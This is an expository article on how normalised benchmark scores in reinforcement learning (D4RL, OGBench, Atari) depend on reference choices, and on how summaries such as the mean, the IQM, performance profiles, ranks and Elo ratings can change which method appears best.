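The controller follows planned waypoints and is not guaranteed to take the fastest route. Suppose an episode in the smallest maze lasts 300 steps. The controller's return of about 162 means it spends a little over half the episode near the target. A ball that somehow spent all 300 steps there would have a normalised score of about 200. A score of 150 in this maze is therefore an ordinary result for a policy that moves faster than the controller, but in AntMaze it could only be a mistake.

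In Fu and colleagues' tests, no method scored above 88.2 on Maze2D, but scores in Flow went much higher with the same kind of reference. On Flow's merging road, a method called AlgaeDICE learned from the hand-built controller's data and scored 196.4, meaning it improved on random driving by almost twice as much as the controller did. Its return was 533.9, compared with the controller's 330.

A trained agent's return isn't the maximum possible either. On the Adroit hammer task, a policy trained to imitate the expert dataset scored 125.6, where 100 is the reference agent's score. An imitating policy would not normally outperform the data it copies by that much, so the reference return is probably lower than the typical return in the expert data.

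The same movement can get very different scores under these rules. The next table gives the scores that four hypothetical balls would get in a 300-step episode under the rules of AntMaze, the sparse Adroit tasks and the smallest Maze2D maze. It also gives the success rate at the last step, which some robot experiments use.

| Behaviour | Success at any step (AntMaze) | Success at the last step | Share of steps at the target (sparse Adroit) | Maze2D score |
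|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arrives after 100 steps and stays | 100 | 100 | 67 | 128 |
| Always arrives after 200 steps and stays | 100 | 100 | 33 | 55 |
| Arrives after 20 steps and stays in half of the episodes, never arrives in the others | 50 | 50 | 47 | 84 |
| Always arrives after 20 steps, stays for 60 steps and leaves | 100 | 0 | 20 | 26 |

The slow but reliable ball in the second row scores higher than the fast but unreliable one in the third on both success rates, but lower on the other two measures. The ball that reaches the goal and then leaves is among the best on one measure and the worst on the other three. AntMaze ends the episode on arrival, which avoids the dispute over when to check for success but also means the robot never has to stop at the goal.

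### HalfCheetah: a score without a goal

HalfCheetah has no goal, so no score corresponds to success. The robot earns reward for running forward and loses a little for the effort. A return of 6,000 gives

100 × (6,000 + 280.18) / (12,135 + 280.18) = 50.6.

This means the robot improved on random movement by half as much as the SAC agent did. It might run steadily at a moderate speed, or run fast for half of each episode and then lie on its back. As in the pen task, the average doesn't show whether the policy is consistently mediocre or alternates between excellent and useless.

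A score of 50 here also doesn't indicate whether a robot is ready for use. Half of SAC's improvement could be ample for a robot that only has to keep up with someone walking, but far too little for one that has to win a race. With an AntMaze score of 50, the user at least knows that the robot will fail to reach the goal about half the time.

### What a table average adds together

*Peng's Q(λ)* proposes an offline method called CPQL and tests it on 29 tasks. The paper adds up the scores within each domain.

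| Domain | Tasks | CPQL's total | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) | 15 | 1,252.1 | 83.5 |
| Adroit | 8 | 166.7 | 20.8 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 397.6 | 66.3 |

The AntMaze average is still a probability of success. If someone picks one of the six tasks at random and runs the corresponding policy once, the chance of success is about 66%.

The locomotion average combines points that represent different returns. One point corresponds to a return of 124 in HalfCheetah, 46 in Walker2d and 33 in Hopper. In each environment, a point is one hundredth of the gap between the return from random movement and the return of a particular SAC agent. If SAC learned to control one robot unusually well, a point is harder to gain in that environment than in the others.

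The Adroit total mostly reflects performance on the pen-turning tasks. The benchmark's eight tasks combine four skills with two datasets each, but the two pen tasks contribute 143.0 of CPQL's 166.7 points. A competing method, CSVE, has a slightly higher total of 168.5, of which 160.7 comes from the pen tasks. CPQL scored higher on five of the eight tasks and tied on one, so CSVE's lead depends on the pen task with human demonstrations, where it scored 106.2 and CPQL scored 72.1. Neither method scored above 0.1 on moving a ball to a target.

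*Peng's Q(λ)* doesn't combine the three domains, but if it did, the average over all 29 tasks would be 62.6, and 69% of the points would come from locomotion, where no task has a goal. To raise this average by one point, a method would need 29 more points in total. It could reach the exit in 29 more of every 100 attempts at one maze, or raise its return on one HalfCheetah task by about 3,600. These improvements would count equally in the average, although nobody has decided that they are equivalent.

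Very different results can also produce the same average. Suppose one method scores 90 in HalfCheetah and 10 in AntMaze, and another scores 50 in both. Both average 50, but the first method's HalfCheetah robot runs almost as well as the SAC agent, while its ant fails to reach the goal nine times out of ten. Someone who needs a robot to reach a goal would choose the second method.

### Different tests under one name

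Even within a single environment, two papers may use the same task name and 0-to-100 scale for different tests, often because the dataset has changed. D4RL's locomotion datasets exist in several versions that all use the same reference scores, so readers can't tell from a normalised score which version a method learned from.

Behavioural cloning, which only imitates the data, shows how much scores may change. On Walker2d with a mixture of medium and expert data, it scores 6.4 in Fu and colleagues' original table and 90.1 in *Peng's Q(λ)*, which uses version 2 of the datasets. On Hopper with the same kind of mixture, its score falls from 111.9 to 53.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the datasets, because the original used 500,000 training updates and the later paper used one million, and the code may also differ. But a reader who compared a new method's score with the wrong baseline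 could easily mistake the difference for progress.

*Peng's Q(λ)* uses version 2 for locomotion and version 0 for Adroit and AntMaze. Its table takes many of the competing scores from earlier papers, but for one older method it does not use the original locomotion results because they came from version 0. This is careful practice, but the paper mentions it only in the appendix.

Datasets with the same name can also differ between sources. The Farama Foundation hosts datasets under the D4RL name that it generated on the same principles as the originals, but it notes that not all of them are the same. For instance, the "partial" kitchen dataset has 136,950 steps in Fu and colleagues' table and 156,560 in Farama's version. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has its own version numbers, and its release 1.1.1 added the version 2 AntMaze data, so "version 1" of the package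 and "version 2" of the data can describe the same files.

Reward conversions, such as subtracting 1 from every AntMaze reward in training, cause a different problem. If researchers then forget to evaluate with the original reward, an ant that reaches the exit on step 400 has a return of −399, and the usual references of 0 and 1 give a score of −39,900. Anyone would notice that. But suppose they also changed the references to match, with −1,000 for an ant that never arrives in 1,000 steps and 0 for one that arrives at once. The same ant would score

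100 × (−399 + 1,000) / 1,000 = 60.1.

The converted score measures the share of the time limit left when the ant arrives, much like the score for the sparse pen task. It could be mistaken for a success rate, but the ant may succeed every time.

For V-D4RL, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only images, Ball and colleagues calculate the normalised return by dividing the episode's return by 10. This formula doesn't set 0 to a random policy's return or 100 to an expert's, so a score of 50 means only that the return was 500.

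Papers also differ in when during training they take the score. Park and colleagues point out that an earlier study reported the best result from any evaluation during training, whereas they average the last three. For QRL, a method that learns a measure of distance between states, the earlier study reported 52 and 53 on two large AntMaze tasks. Park and colleagues' version scored 37 and 38, although most of the other methods they reimplemented did as well as before or better.

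Reporting only the best of several evaluations raises the score even when the policy never changes. If a policy succeeds 40% of the time and each evaluation has 100 attempts, each result has a standard error of 4.9 points. The best of ten evaluations then averages about 47.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. Real policies also get better and worse during training, which increases the effect. This could account for much of the gap in QRL's scores, though differences in code or settings could also contribute.

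Tuning can have a similar effect. Fu and colleagues recommended tuning settings on some tasks, including HalfCheetah, Walker2d, the pen and the door, and keeping others, including Hopper and the hammer, for the final test. *Peng's Q(λ)* chose two settings from a grid of 56 combinations and reports both groups of tasks together. A method is likely to score higher on tasks whose final scores were used to choose its settings than on new tasks.

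### From one goal to five

Park and colleagues' OGBench does not use reference agents. It reports success rates averaged over five goals per task, with the start and goal varied slightly at random in each attempt. These rates have the same meaning whether the agent is a ball, a humanoid robot or an arm that moves blocks.

The original AntMaze has only one fixed goal per maze, and Park and colleagues argue that this can give a misleading picture of methods meant to reach any goal. They tested six methods in the same large maze, first with D4RL's datasets and single goal, then with OGBench's dataset and five goals. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

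| Method | D4RL "diverse" data, one goal | D4RL "play" data, one goal | OGBench data, five goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 87 | 87 | 91 |
| CRL | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| GCIVL | 64 | 58 | 16 |
| GCIQL | 64 | 55 | 34 |
| GCBC | 41 | 39 | 24 |
| QRL | 37 | 38 | 75 |

GCIQL, the goal-conditioned version of IQL, beat QRL by 27 and 17 points with a single goal but lost by 41 with five. These gaps are larger than the two methods' standard deviations between training runs (4 to 14 points), so they are unlikely to be due to chance. GCIVL, a close relative of GCIQL, fell from third place to last. The two best methods kept their positions, so someone looking only for the best method would have picked the same one from either test.

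The datasets changed along with the number of goals, though Park and colleagues present the reversal as a reason not to evaluate with one goal. Fu and colleagues' data suit the one goal that their benchmark tests, while OGBench's data come from a robot that repeatedly travels to random places in the maze. QRL may have gained because it is better at reaching many goals, because it learns better from the new data, or both.

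Suppose the number of goals alone explained the difference between the D4RL and OGBench scores, and each method's success rate on D4RL's "diverse" goal carried over unchanged to one of the five OGBench goals. To reach the reported averages, GCIQL would then have to succeed 26.5% of the time on the other four goals, and QRL 84.5%. This is possible, but a direct test would require training both methods on the same data and reporting each goal separately.

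Separate results for each goal would also distinguish a method that is unreliable everywhere from one that has learned only part of the maze. Both can average 50 over five goals, the first if it reaches every goal half the time, and the second if it always reaches two goals, reaches a third half the time and never reaches the other two.

A common unit also doesn't make tasks equally difficult. In OGBench's large ant maze, HIQL succeeded 91% of the time after learning from long journeys, 67% after learning from short journeys that it had to join together, and 4% after learning from mostly random movement. The maze, robot and scoring rule were the same in all three cases. OGBench also aims to include at least one task of each type on which the best current method would succeed 20% to 30% of the time. A success rate of 25% on such a task may therefore be the best available, while 50% on an easier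 task may be poor.

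## Can the choice of reference scores change which method wins?

Changing the reference scores can change the order of the methods when results are averaged across several environments, because each environment's weight in the average depends on its reference scores. Within a single environment, the order stays the same as long as the high reference is above the low one.

### One environment

Let L and H be the low and high references, and let methods A and B have raw scores s_A and s_B. The difference between their normalised scores is

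100 × (s_A − L) / (H − L) − 100 × (s_B − L) / (H − L) = 100 × (s_A − s_B) / (H − L).

If H is above L, the right-hand side has the same sign as s_A − s_B, so the method with the higher raw score also has the higher normalised score. The low reference affects the difference only through the gap H − L, so raising both references by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged.

H is not always above L. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced what became the standard software for testing agents on Atari console games. In its results for the game Boxing, a random agent averaged −1 and a human beginner averaged −2. With these as L and H, an agent that scored 44 would get a normalised score of −4,500 and one that scored 12 would get −1,300, so the weaker agent would appear better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*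 (2025) avoids this by dividing by the absolute value of the gap between H and L.

### Several environments

With n environments, the difference between the two methods' average scores is

(100 / n) × [(s_A1 − s_B1) / (H₁ − L₁) + … + (s_An − s_Bn) / (H_n − L_n)].

The average is therefore a weighted sum of raw differences. Each environment's weight is one over its reference gap, so halving the gap doubles the weight. If every gap grows by the same factor, all the weights shrink by that factor and the methods stay in the same order, so only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

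Suppose method A scores 0.50 in the first environment and 3,000 in the second, and method B scores 0.60 and 2,500. Both low references are 0. With high references of 1 and 10,000, A's normalised scores are 50 and 30, an average of 40, and B's are 60 and 25, an average of 42.5, so B wins. If the second high reference is 4,000 instead, A's normalised scores are 50 and 75, an average of 62.5, and B's are 60 and 62.5, an average of 61.25, so A wins with the same raw scores.

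B always leads by 10 points in the first environment. In the second, A leads by 100 × 500 / H points, which is 10 when H = 5,000. A therefore has the higher average when H is below 5,000, and B does when H is above it.

This kind of reversal is possible only if each method has the higher raw score in at least one environment. If A has the higher raw score in every environment, every term in the sum is positive, so no valid references can put B in front. Otherwise, we can make either method win by making the gap between the reference scores small enough in an environment where that method leads.

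### What one point is worth in an Atari game

Most researchers who test agents on Atari games report a human-normalised score, with a random agent at 0 and a human player at 100. (Many papers write 1 instead of 100.) *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still uses such a scale. The usual human scores come from a 2015 study that introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning with a neural network. Its human players were professional game testers with about two hours of practice per game. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, list the reference scores for 26 games, including these two:

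| Game | Random agent | Human | Gap | Normalised value of one raw point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 3.47 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 | 0.0014 |

One point in Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, counts as much as about 2,400 points in Private Eye, where the player must explore many scenes to find rewards.

Results for an agent called STORM show this effect. Its published scores are 16 in Breakout and 7,781 in Private Eye. When Lu and colleagues retrained it, it scored 36.9 and 100. On the normalised scale, the retrained agent gained 73 points in Breakout and lost 11 in Private Eye, so its average over the two games rose by 31 points even though it lost nearly all its progress in Private Eye. The Breakout gain may be partly luck, because scores varied so much over the 20 test episodes that the average of 36.9 has a standard error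 of about 15 raw points.

The meaning of a human-normalised score depends on who the human was. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the beginner in Bellemare and colleagues' tests scored 156 and their random agent scored 108. The professional tester scored 42,054.7, and the matching random score is 68.4. The best of the 2012 learning agents scored 665, which is 1,160% on the beginner's scale and 1.4% on the professional's. The 2012 tests stopped play after five minutes, and the beginner's scores were only meant to give a rough idea of the agents' level.

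### A few games that decide the average

Bellemare and colleagues had already found that one game could dominate an average. In one of their normalisation methods, the low and high references were the worst and best scores from 37 very simple agents, such as one that repeats the same action. In the space shooter Zaxxon, the worst of these agents scored 0 and the best scored about 2 points. A learning method called LSH scored 3,365, or roughly 170,000 on a scale where the worst simple agent gets 0 and the best gets 100. This one result added about 3,000 points to LSH's average over 55 games.

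LSH therefore looked far better than the other four learning methods. But in game-by-game comparisons, it was significantly better than BASS in 17 games and significantly worse in 36. Two other methods also beat LSH in more games than they lost to it.

Using human scores as references reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *The Reactor*, Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a mean of human-normalised scores gives extra weight to games that computers play well and people play badly. They estimated that ten of the 57 games usually tested can explain more than half of the variation between algorithms.

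The median, the score of the middle game, has the opposite fault. It can stay the same even when an agent makes real progress on one of the hardest sparse-reward games. Their example was Montezuma's Revenge, where the human reference is 4,753, so an agent with 2,500 points gets a normalised score of 53 and an agent with none gets 0. The agents of the time had medians between 100 and 250, so both scores fall below the middle of the list and the median is the same with either one.

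As agents improved, their mean scores came to depend more heavily on a few games. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, reported a mean human-normalised score of 9,620% over 57 games for their agent GDI-H³, or 96 times the human level. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives the results for each game. In James Bond, the agent scored 620,780 points against a human reference of 303, and this game alone accounts for 41% of the mean. The agent scored below the human reference in seven games, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge.

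Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar imbalance on a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent only about two hours of play per game. They split the games in half by whether four earlier agents had averaged more than 75. DIAMOND had the best overall mean, 146, but its mean was 21 times lower on the harder half than on the easier half, which works out at about 13 against 279. Some gap was to be expected, because the split depended on how well similar agents had scored, but the split doesn't explain why DIAMOND did worse on the harder half than every other agent in the comparison.

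### Muted games and published reversals

A very high human score has the opposite effect from a very low one and can make the differences between methods almost disappear. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) noticed this for some games. In their table of raw scores for the same 26-game benchmark, the best of seven methods scored 683 in Seaquest and the worst scored 287, a gap of less than one point on the human-normalised scale. In Crazy Climber, the gap between the best and worst methods is 201 points on that scale.

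The difference between 683 and 287 barely affects the average. That is reasonable for measuring how close agents are to human play, since both scores are close to nothing when a person can score 42,000. It may be a fault for comparing learning methods, since a score more than twice as high may be useful evidence that one method is better.

Schwarzer and colleagues therefore also reported every average on a second scale, which sets DQN's score after 50 million steps to 100 instead of the human's score. The methods rank differently on the two scales. Of the four in the next table, SimPLe and Rainbow with altered images are the only pair that stays in the same order.

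| Method | Mean, human = 100 | Mean, DQN = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 44.3 | 23.2 |
| CURL | 38.1 | 32.5 |
| Rainbow with altered images | 48.0 | 28.4 |
| Rainbow without altered images | 24.0 | 37.4 |

SimPLe learns to predict what the game will do next and practises on its predictions, while CURL learns from altered copies of the screen. SimPLe's mean score on the human scale is 6.2 points higher than CURL's, but this lead depends on one game, Crazy Climber, where SimPLe scored 62,584 and CURL scored 12,147. That difference adds 7.7 points to SimPLe's lead, and CURL is slightly ahead on average across the other 25 games.

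The two versions of Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, also swap ranks. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the high DQN-normalised mean of the version without altered images to an unusually good result in Private Eye. DQN does badly in that game, so the reference gap is small and each point adds a lot to the DQN-normalised score. The same result barely raises the human-normalised mean.

The human testers had a median of 99 on the DQN scale but a mean of 2,338, so they were about as good as DQN in a typical game but looked 23 times better when judged by the mean. A mean of ratios can also make two agents each look far better than the other. Suppose agent X scores 10 in one game and 1 in another, agent Y scores 1 and 10, and both low references are 0. If Y's scores are the high references, X averages (1,000 + 10) / 2 = 505. Y also averages 505 if X's scores are the high references instead.

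### Capping scores at 100

One way to stop a game like James Bond from dominating is to count every score above 100 as 100. In the weighted sum, each environment then keeps its usual weight until a method reaches the high reference, and further improvement adds nothing. The high reference now sets both the weight and the cap, so changing it can change the winner in two ways. The next table applies this cap to methods A and B from the earlier example.

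| High reference in the second environment | A, no cap | B, no cap | A, capped | B, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 42.5 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 5,000 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 62.5 | 61.25 | 62.5 | 61.25 |
| 2,500 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

Without a cap, A wins whenever the reference is below 5,000. With a cap, A wins only between about 2,778 and 5,000. Below that range, A gets little or no credit for its extra points in the second environment, so B wins because of its higher success rate in the first.

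In Fan's comparison, Agent57, which was designed to reach the human level in all 57 games, leads on capped scores, but MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, leads on both the uncapped mean and median. An uncapped mean lets very high scores in some games make up for poor scores in others, so capping favours an agent with no bad games. A capped mean is useful for measuring how far an agent still falls short of the reference, but once both agents reach the cap in most games, it can't show which is better at those games.

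### Using the human record as the reference

The professional testers scored far below the best human players. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected world records for 58 games. On the usual human scale, where 100 is the tester's score, the records had a median of about 4,400 and a mean of about 99,300, while Rainbow had a median of 200 and a mean of 800. They argued that claims of superhuman play were misleading and proposed setting 100 to the world record instead. On that scale, Rainbow's originally reported scores have a median of 4.2 and a mean of 24.1, and exceed the record in only two games.

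Changing the reference does not always change the order. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compares three agents on several scales:

| Scale | Human tester | PPO | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, tester = 100 | 100 | 892 | 3,054 | 3,381 | 123,001 |
| Mean, record = 100 | 13 | 21 | 66 | 74 | 100 |
| Mean, record = 100, capped at 100 | 13 | 21 | 34 | 38 | 100 |

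DreamerV3 comes first and PPO last on every scale, but how good they look varies widely. Depending on the scale, the same DreamerV3 results are 34 times the tester's level, three-quarters of the record, or a little over a third of the record.

Using the record as the reference also changes how much each game counts relative to the others. In Bowling, the record is 300 and the tester scored 161, so the gap between the random score and the reference doubles. In Berzerk, a shooting game, the record is 1,057,940 and the tester scored 2,630, so the gap grows about 420 times. DreamerV3 leads MuZero in both games. Switching from the tester's scale to the record scale cuts its lead from 353 points to 0.8 in Berzerk and from 85 to 42 in Bowling.

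*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends the record scale with a cap at 100, on the grounds that it takes all games into account to a similar degree. The cap gives every game the same maximum, but a game can still have almost no influence on a comparison if its record is far beyond what any agent achieves, as in Berzerk. Schwarzer and colleagues found the same muting effect with the tester's scores.

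Some records, however, are easy to beat. MuZero scored 42,742 in Assault, where the record is 8,647, which gives it 505 on the record scale. Scores like this are why the cap nearly halves MuZero's mean. Toromanoff and colleagues chose a looser cap of 200. With this cap, an agent called LBC has a mean of 77 on the record scale, compared with 11,236 on the tester's scale, according to figures in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

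Fan reports that MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H³ on the tester's scale but a lower one on the record scale. GDI-H³ beat only 22 of the 57 records, but its uncapped mean on the record scale is 154, ahead of Agent57's 126. Fan recommends the record scale, which favours GDI-H³, a method Fan helped to develop. There are good independent reasons to compare agents with the best human players, so this does not make the recommendation wrong, but it shows why it helps to fix the scale before seeing the results.

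A human record also has to come from a test comparable to the agent's. Many players set their records over several hours, whereas researchers often stop an agent after 30 minutes or even five. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow's mean on the record scale rose from 14.9 with five-minute episodes to 24.5 with no fixed limit. They recommend letting the agent play until the game ends or five minutes pass without a reward. Fan prefers a 30-minute limit, partly to require agents to score quickly, but compares half an hour of play with records that may have taken much longer.

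### Why researchers normalise anyway

Averaging raw scores would be worse. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command can reach 999,900, so Chopper Command would dominate any raw mean, as Fan notes. A raw average is also a weighted sum, with every gap the same size. In the earlier example, A's raw average is 1,500.25 and B's is 1,250.3, so B would still lose if it raised its score in the first environment from 0.60 to a perfect 1. Normalisation replaces weights set by the game designers' choice of points with weights that at least depend on somebody's performance.

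Those weights do not make the games equally difficult. Bellemare and colleagues wanted a scale on which equal scores in two games mean that an agent plays both equally well, and they presented their formulas as attempts to approach that ideal. Normalisation puts scores from different games in comparable units, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* implies when it describes normalisation as enabling fair comparison across games, but equal normalised scores do not necessarily mean equally good play.

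Fixed references also keep results from different papers on the same scale. The alternative is to use the best and worst scores among the methods being compared, so that every score falls between 0 and 100. Bellemare and colleagues tried this too, and BASS scored 100 in the game Venture although no agent came close to a human player. The scale also depends on which methods are compared. If A and B are the only methods, each gets 100 in one environment and 0 in the other, so they tie at 50. Adding a third method can put either one ahead. If it scores 0 and 2,400 in the two environments, A leads B by 91.7 to 58.3. If it scores 0.40 and 0 instead, B leads A by 91.7 to 75.

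Fixed references help only if everyone uses the same ones. Lu and colleagues list 2,360 as the random score in Battle Zone, but Fan's table has 236, apparently because of a dropped digit. Using the lower figure reduces Rainbow's normalised score in that game from 171 to 167. In *ANO* (2026), most Atari references come from the 2015 study, but those for three games come from another paper and are suspiciously round, such as a random score of 0 and a human score of 3,000 for Elevator Action. If a careful measurement put that human score at 6,000, the game's weight in the average would halve.

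Readers can test a ranking against such choices if a paper gives raw scores for every game. SPR, the method Schwarzer and colleagues proposed, had a higher raw score than DrQ, the previous best method, in 23 of 26 games. On both the human and the DQN scales, it also had the highest mean and median of all the methods they compared. Its first place is therefore much safer than SimPLe's lead over CURL, which disappears if we change the references or leave out Crazy Climber.

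## Which summaries compare environments more fairly?

In an average of normalised scores, each environment's weight depends on its reference scores. Other summaries limit that influence, but each omits some information, which on sparse-reward tasks can include an agent's first successes.

We can compare the summaries using a small table of success rates, in per cent, for three imaginary methods on eight goal-reaching tasks. Explorer reaches the goal 35% of the time on two tasks that Baseline never solves, and matches Baseline on the other six. Polisher never solves those two tasks either, but scores five percentage points higher than Baseline on each of the next four.

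| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Explorer | 35 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Polisher | 0 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 100 | 100 |

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) as an alternative to the median. To calculate the IQM, researchers train a new agent from scratch for each run, pool the normalised scores from all runs on all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Baseline has one score per task, so its two zeros and two 100s drop out, and its IQM is (40 + 50 + 60 + 70) / 4 = 55.

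Extreme scores affect the IQM less than the mean. On a scale without an upper limit, raising Baseline's last score from 100 to 900 would raise its mean from 52.5 to 152.5 but leave its IQM at 55. Some failures also change the IQM but not the median. If Baseline's score on task 3 fell from 40 to 0, its median would stay at 55 but its IQM would drop to 45.

| Summary | Baseline | Explorer | Polisher |
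|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52.5 | 61.25 | 55 |
| Median | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| IQM | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Tasks with any success | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Explorer's progress on the two tasks it has begun to solve does not raise its IQM, because 35 is still in the lowest quarter of its scores, which the IQM leaves out. Polisher has the highest IQM even though it never reaches the goal on a quarter of the tasks.

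Whether the interquartile mean (IQM) should discard extreme scores depends on why they are extreme. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the IQM mainly for collections of environments such as Atari, where nearly trivial and nearly impossible games can distort a comparison, but warns that it can hide rare but total failures. In a small grid task called Cliff World, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal.

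Pooling makes it hard to tell whether the IQM has dropped unlucky runs or whole environments. Lim and colleagues point out that scores on the 26-game Atari benchmark differ so much between games that the IQM removes entire games.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, describe a case in which the IQM hid failed runs in sparse-reward mazes. They compared methods for choosing where an agent should explore next, and scored how much of each environment the agent covered. One version of their own method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median coverage, because it collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. On the hardest ant maze, its coverage averaged 0.091, compared with 0.323 for their main version. The median reflected the collapses because they calculated it from each environment's average, which included the failed runs.

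Yang and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer the IQM, since it measures typical performance. That is reasonable for someone who can train several agents and keep the best, but someone who can train only one agent in a hard maze needs to know how often training collapses.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 100, higher scores count as 100, so the gap is 100 minus the capped mean from the previous section. It is 47.5 for Baseline, 45 for Polisher and 38.75 for Explorer, so it does reflect Explorer's new successes.

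Both the IQM and the optimality gap still need reference scores. If lowering the high reference score for task 3 raised Baseline's normalised score on that task from 40 to 80, Baseline's IQM would rise from 55 to 65 with no change in the agent.

### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A performance profile is a curve showing the share of scores above each threshold. Three points on each curve are enough to see the differences here.

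| Share of scores above | Baseline | Explorer | Polisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 90 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Explorer's curve is never below Baseline's, so Explorer is at least as good at every threshold. The curves for Explorer and Polisher cross, so the better choice depends on whether the user needs some success on every task or more success on the tasks already within reach. The left end of the curve is especially useful for sparse tasks because it gives the share of scores above zero.

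Agarwal and colleagues recommend these curves because they show variation that a single number hides. When no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. One extreme run has little effect on the curve's height, changing it by at most one divided by the number of scores.

The probability of improvement measures only how likely a run of method X is to beat a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task. For each task, researchers compare every run of X with every run of Y, count a tie as half a win, and take the share of wins. They then average these shares over tasks. Polisher's probability of improvement over Baseline is (4 + 4 × 0.5) / 8 = 75%, while Explorer's is (2 + 6 × 0.5) / 8 = 62.5%. Polisher's four gains of five points count for more than Explorer's two gains of 35 because the calculation ignores the size of each gain.

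A method can have better summary scores across many games without improving on a sparse-reward one. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) test RLE, a method that encourages varied behaviour by giving the agent random extra rewards. Over 57 Atari games, RLE had a higher IQM than three alternatives, and its probability of improvement over each was reliably above 50%. But Mahankali and colleagues say that it did not improve performance on the sparse-reward game Montezuma's Revenge.

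RND gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and was known for doing well in games that are hard to explore. Its probability of improvement over PPO, a standard algorithm without such a bonus, was below 50%. A method that helps in a few games with very sparse rewards can look worse than the standard algorithm by this measure, even if those games are the reason to use it.

The measure is still useful for testing claims of general progress. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 game-like tasks, and found that several methods published as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the earlier method, and one had a 40–50% chance.

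### Ranks and Elo ratings

Ranks need no reference scores because they depend only on which method did better. Researchers rank the methods on each task, give tied methods the average of the ranks they share, and then average each method's ranks over all tasks. A lower mean rank is better. In the small table, Polisher has a mean rank of 1.63, Explorer 2.00 and Baseline 2.38.

Elo ratings, best known from chess, treat each task as a match that the method with the higher score wins. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Polisher beats Explorer on four tasks, loses on two and ties on two, which gives odds of 5 to 3, counting each tie as half a win. With only these two methods in the pool, Polisher's lead is 400 × log₁₀(5/3), or about 89 points.

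Gruslys and colleagues used mean rank and Elo rating to compare agents on 57 Atari games so that each game would count equally. When test episodes began from positions that human players had reached, their agent Reactor had a higher median human-normalised score than Rainbow (165 against 153). But Rainbow had the better mean rank (4.18 against 4.58) and the higher Elo rating (186 against 156).

A drawback of giving each game equal weight is that a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. In a second set of tests, Reactor scored 2,643.5 in Montezuma's Revenge and Rainbow scored 384. In Pitfall, which is also hard to explore, Rainbow scored 0 and Reactor scored −3.5, while the human reference was 6,463.7. Each agent gets one win, although neither made real progress in Pitfall.

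Ranks also depend on which other methods are included, so two methods can change order even when their own scores stay the same. Suppose we add two weak methods to the small table, each with a score of 20 on the first two tasks and 0 on the rest. Polisher scores 0 on tasks 1 and 2, so it drops two places on each, while Explorer's ranks don't change. Polisher's mean rank becomes 2.13, and Explorer's 2.00 is now the best.

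### One ability scale for AI models

A mean rank is easy to interpret only if every method has results on the same tasks, which is rarely true of AI models. Old models have no results on new benchmarks, and developers stop running benchmarks that have become too easy.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with the gaps by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and a single ability for each model. Their equation is

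expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that made the squared errors small.

Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the whole scale while reducing the slopes to match. Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. GPT-4 then has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their expected scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and the same slope, their expected scores would be 26% and 50%.

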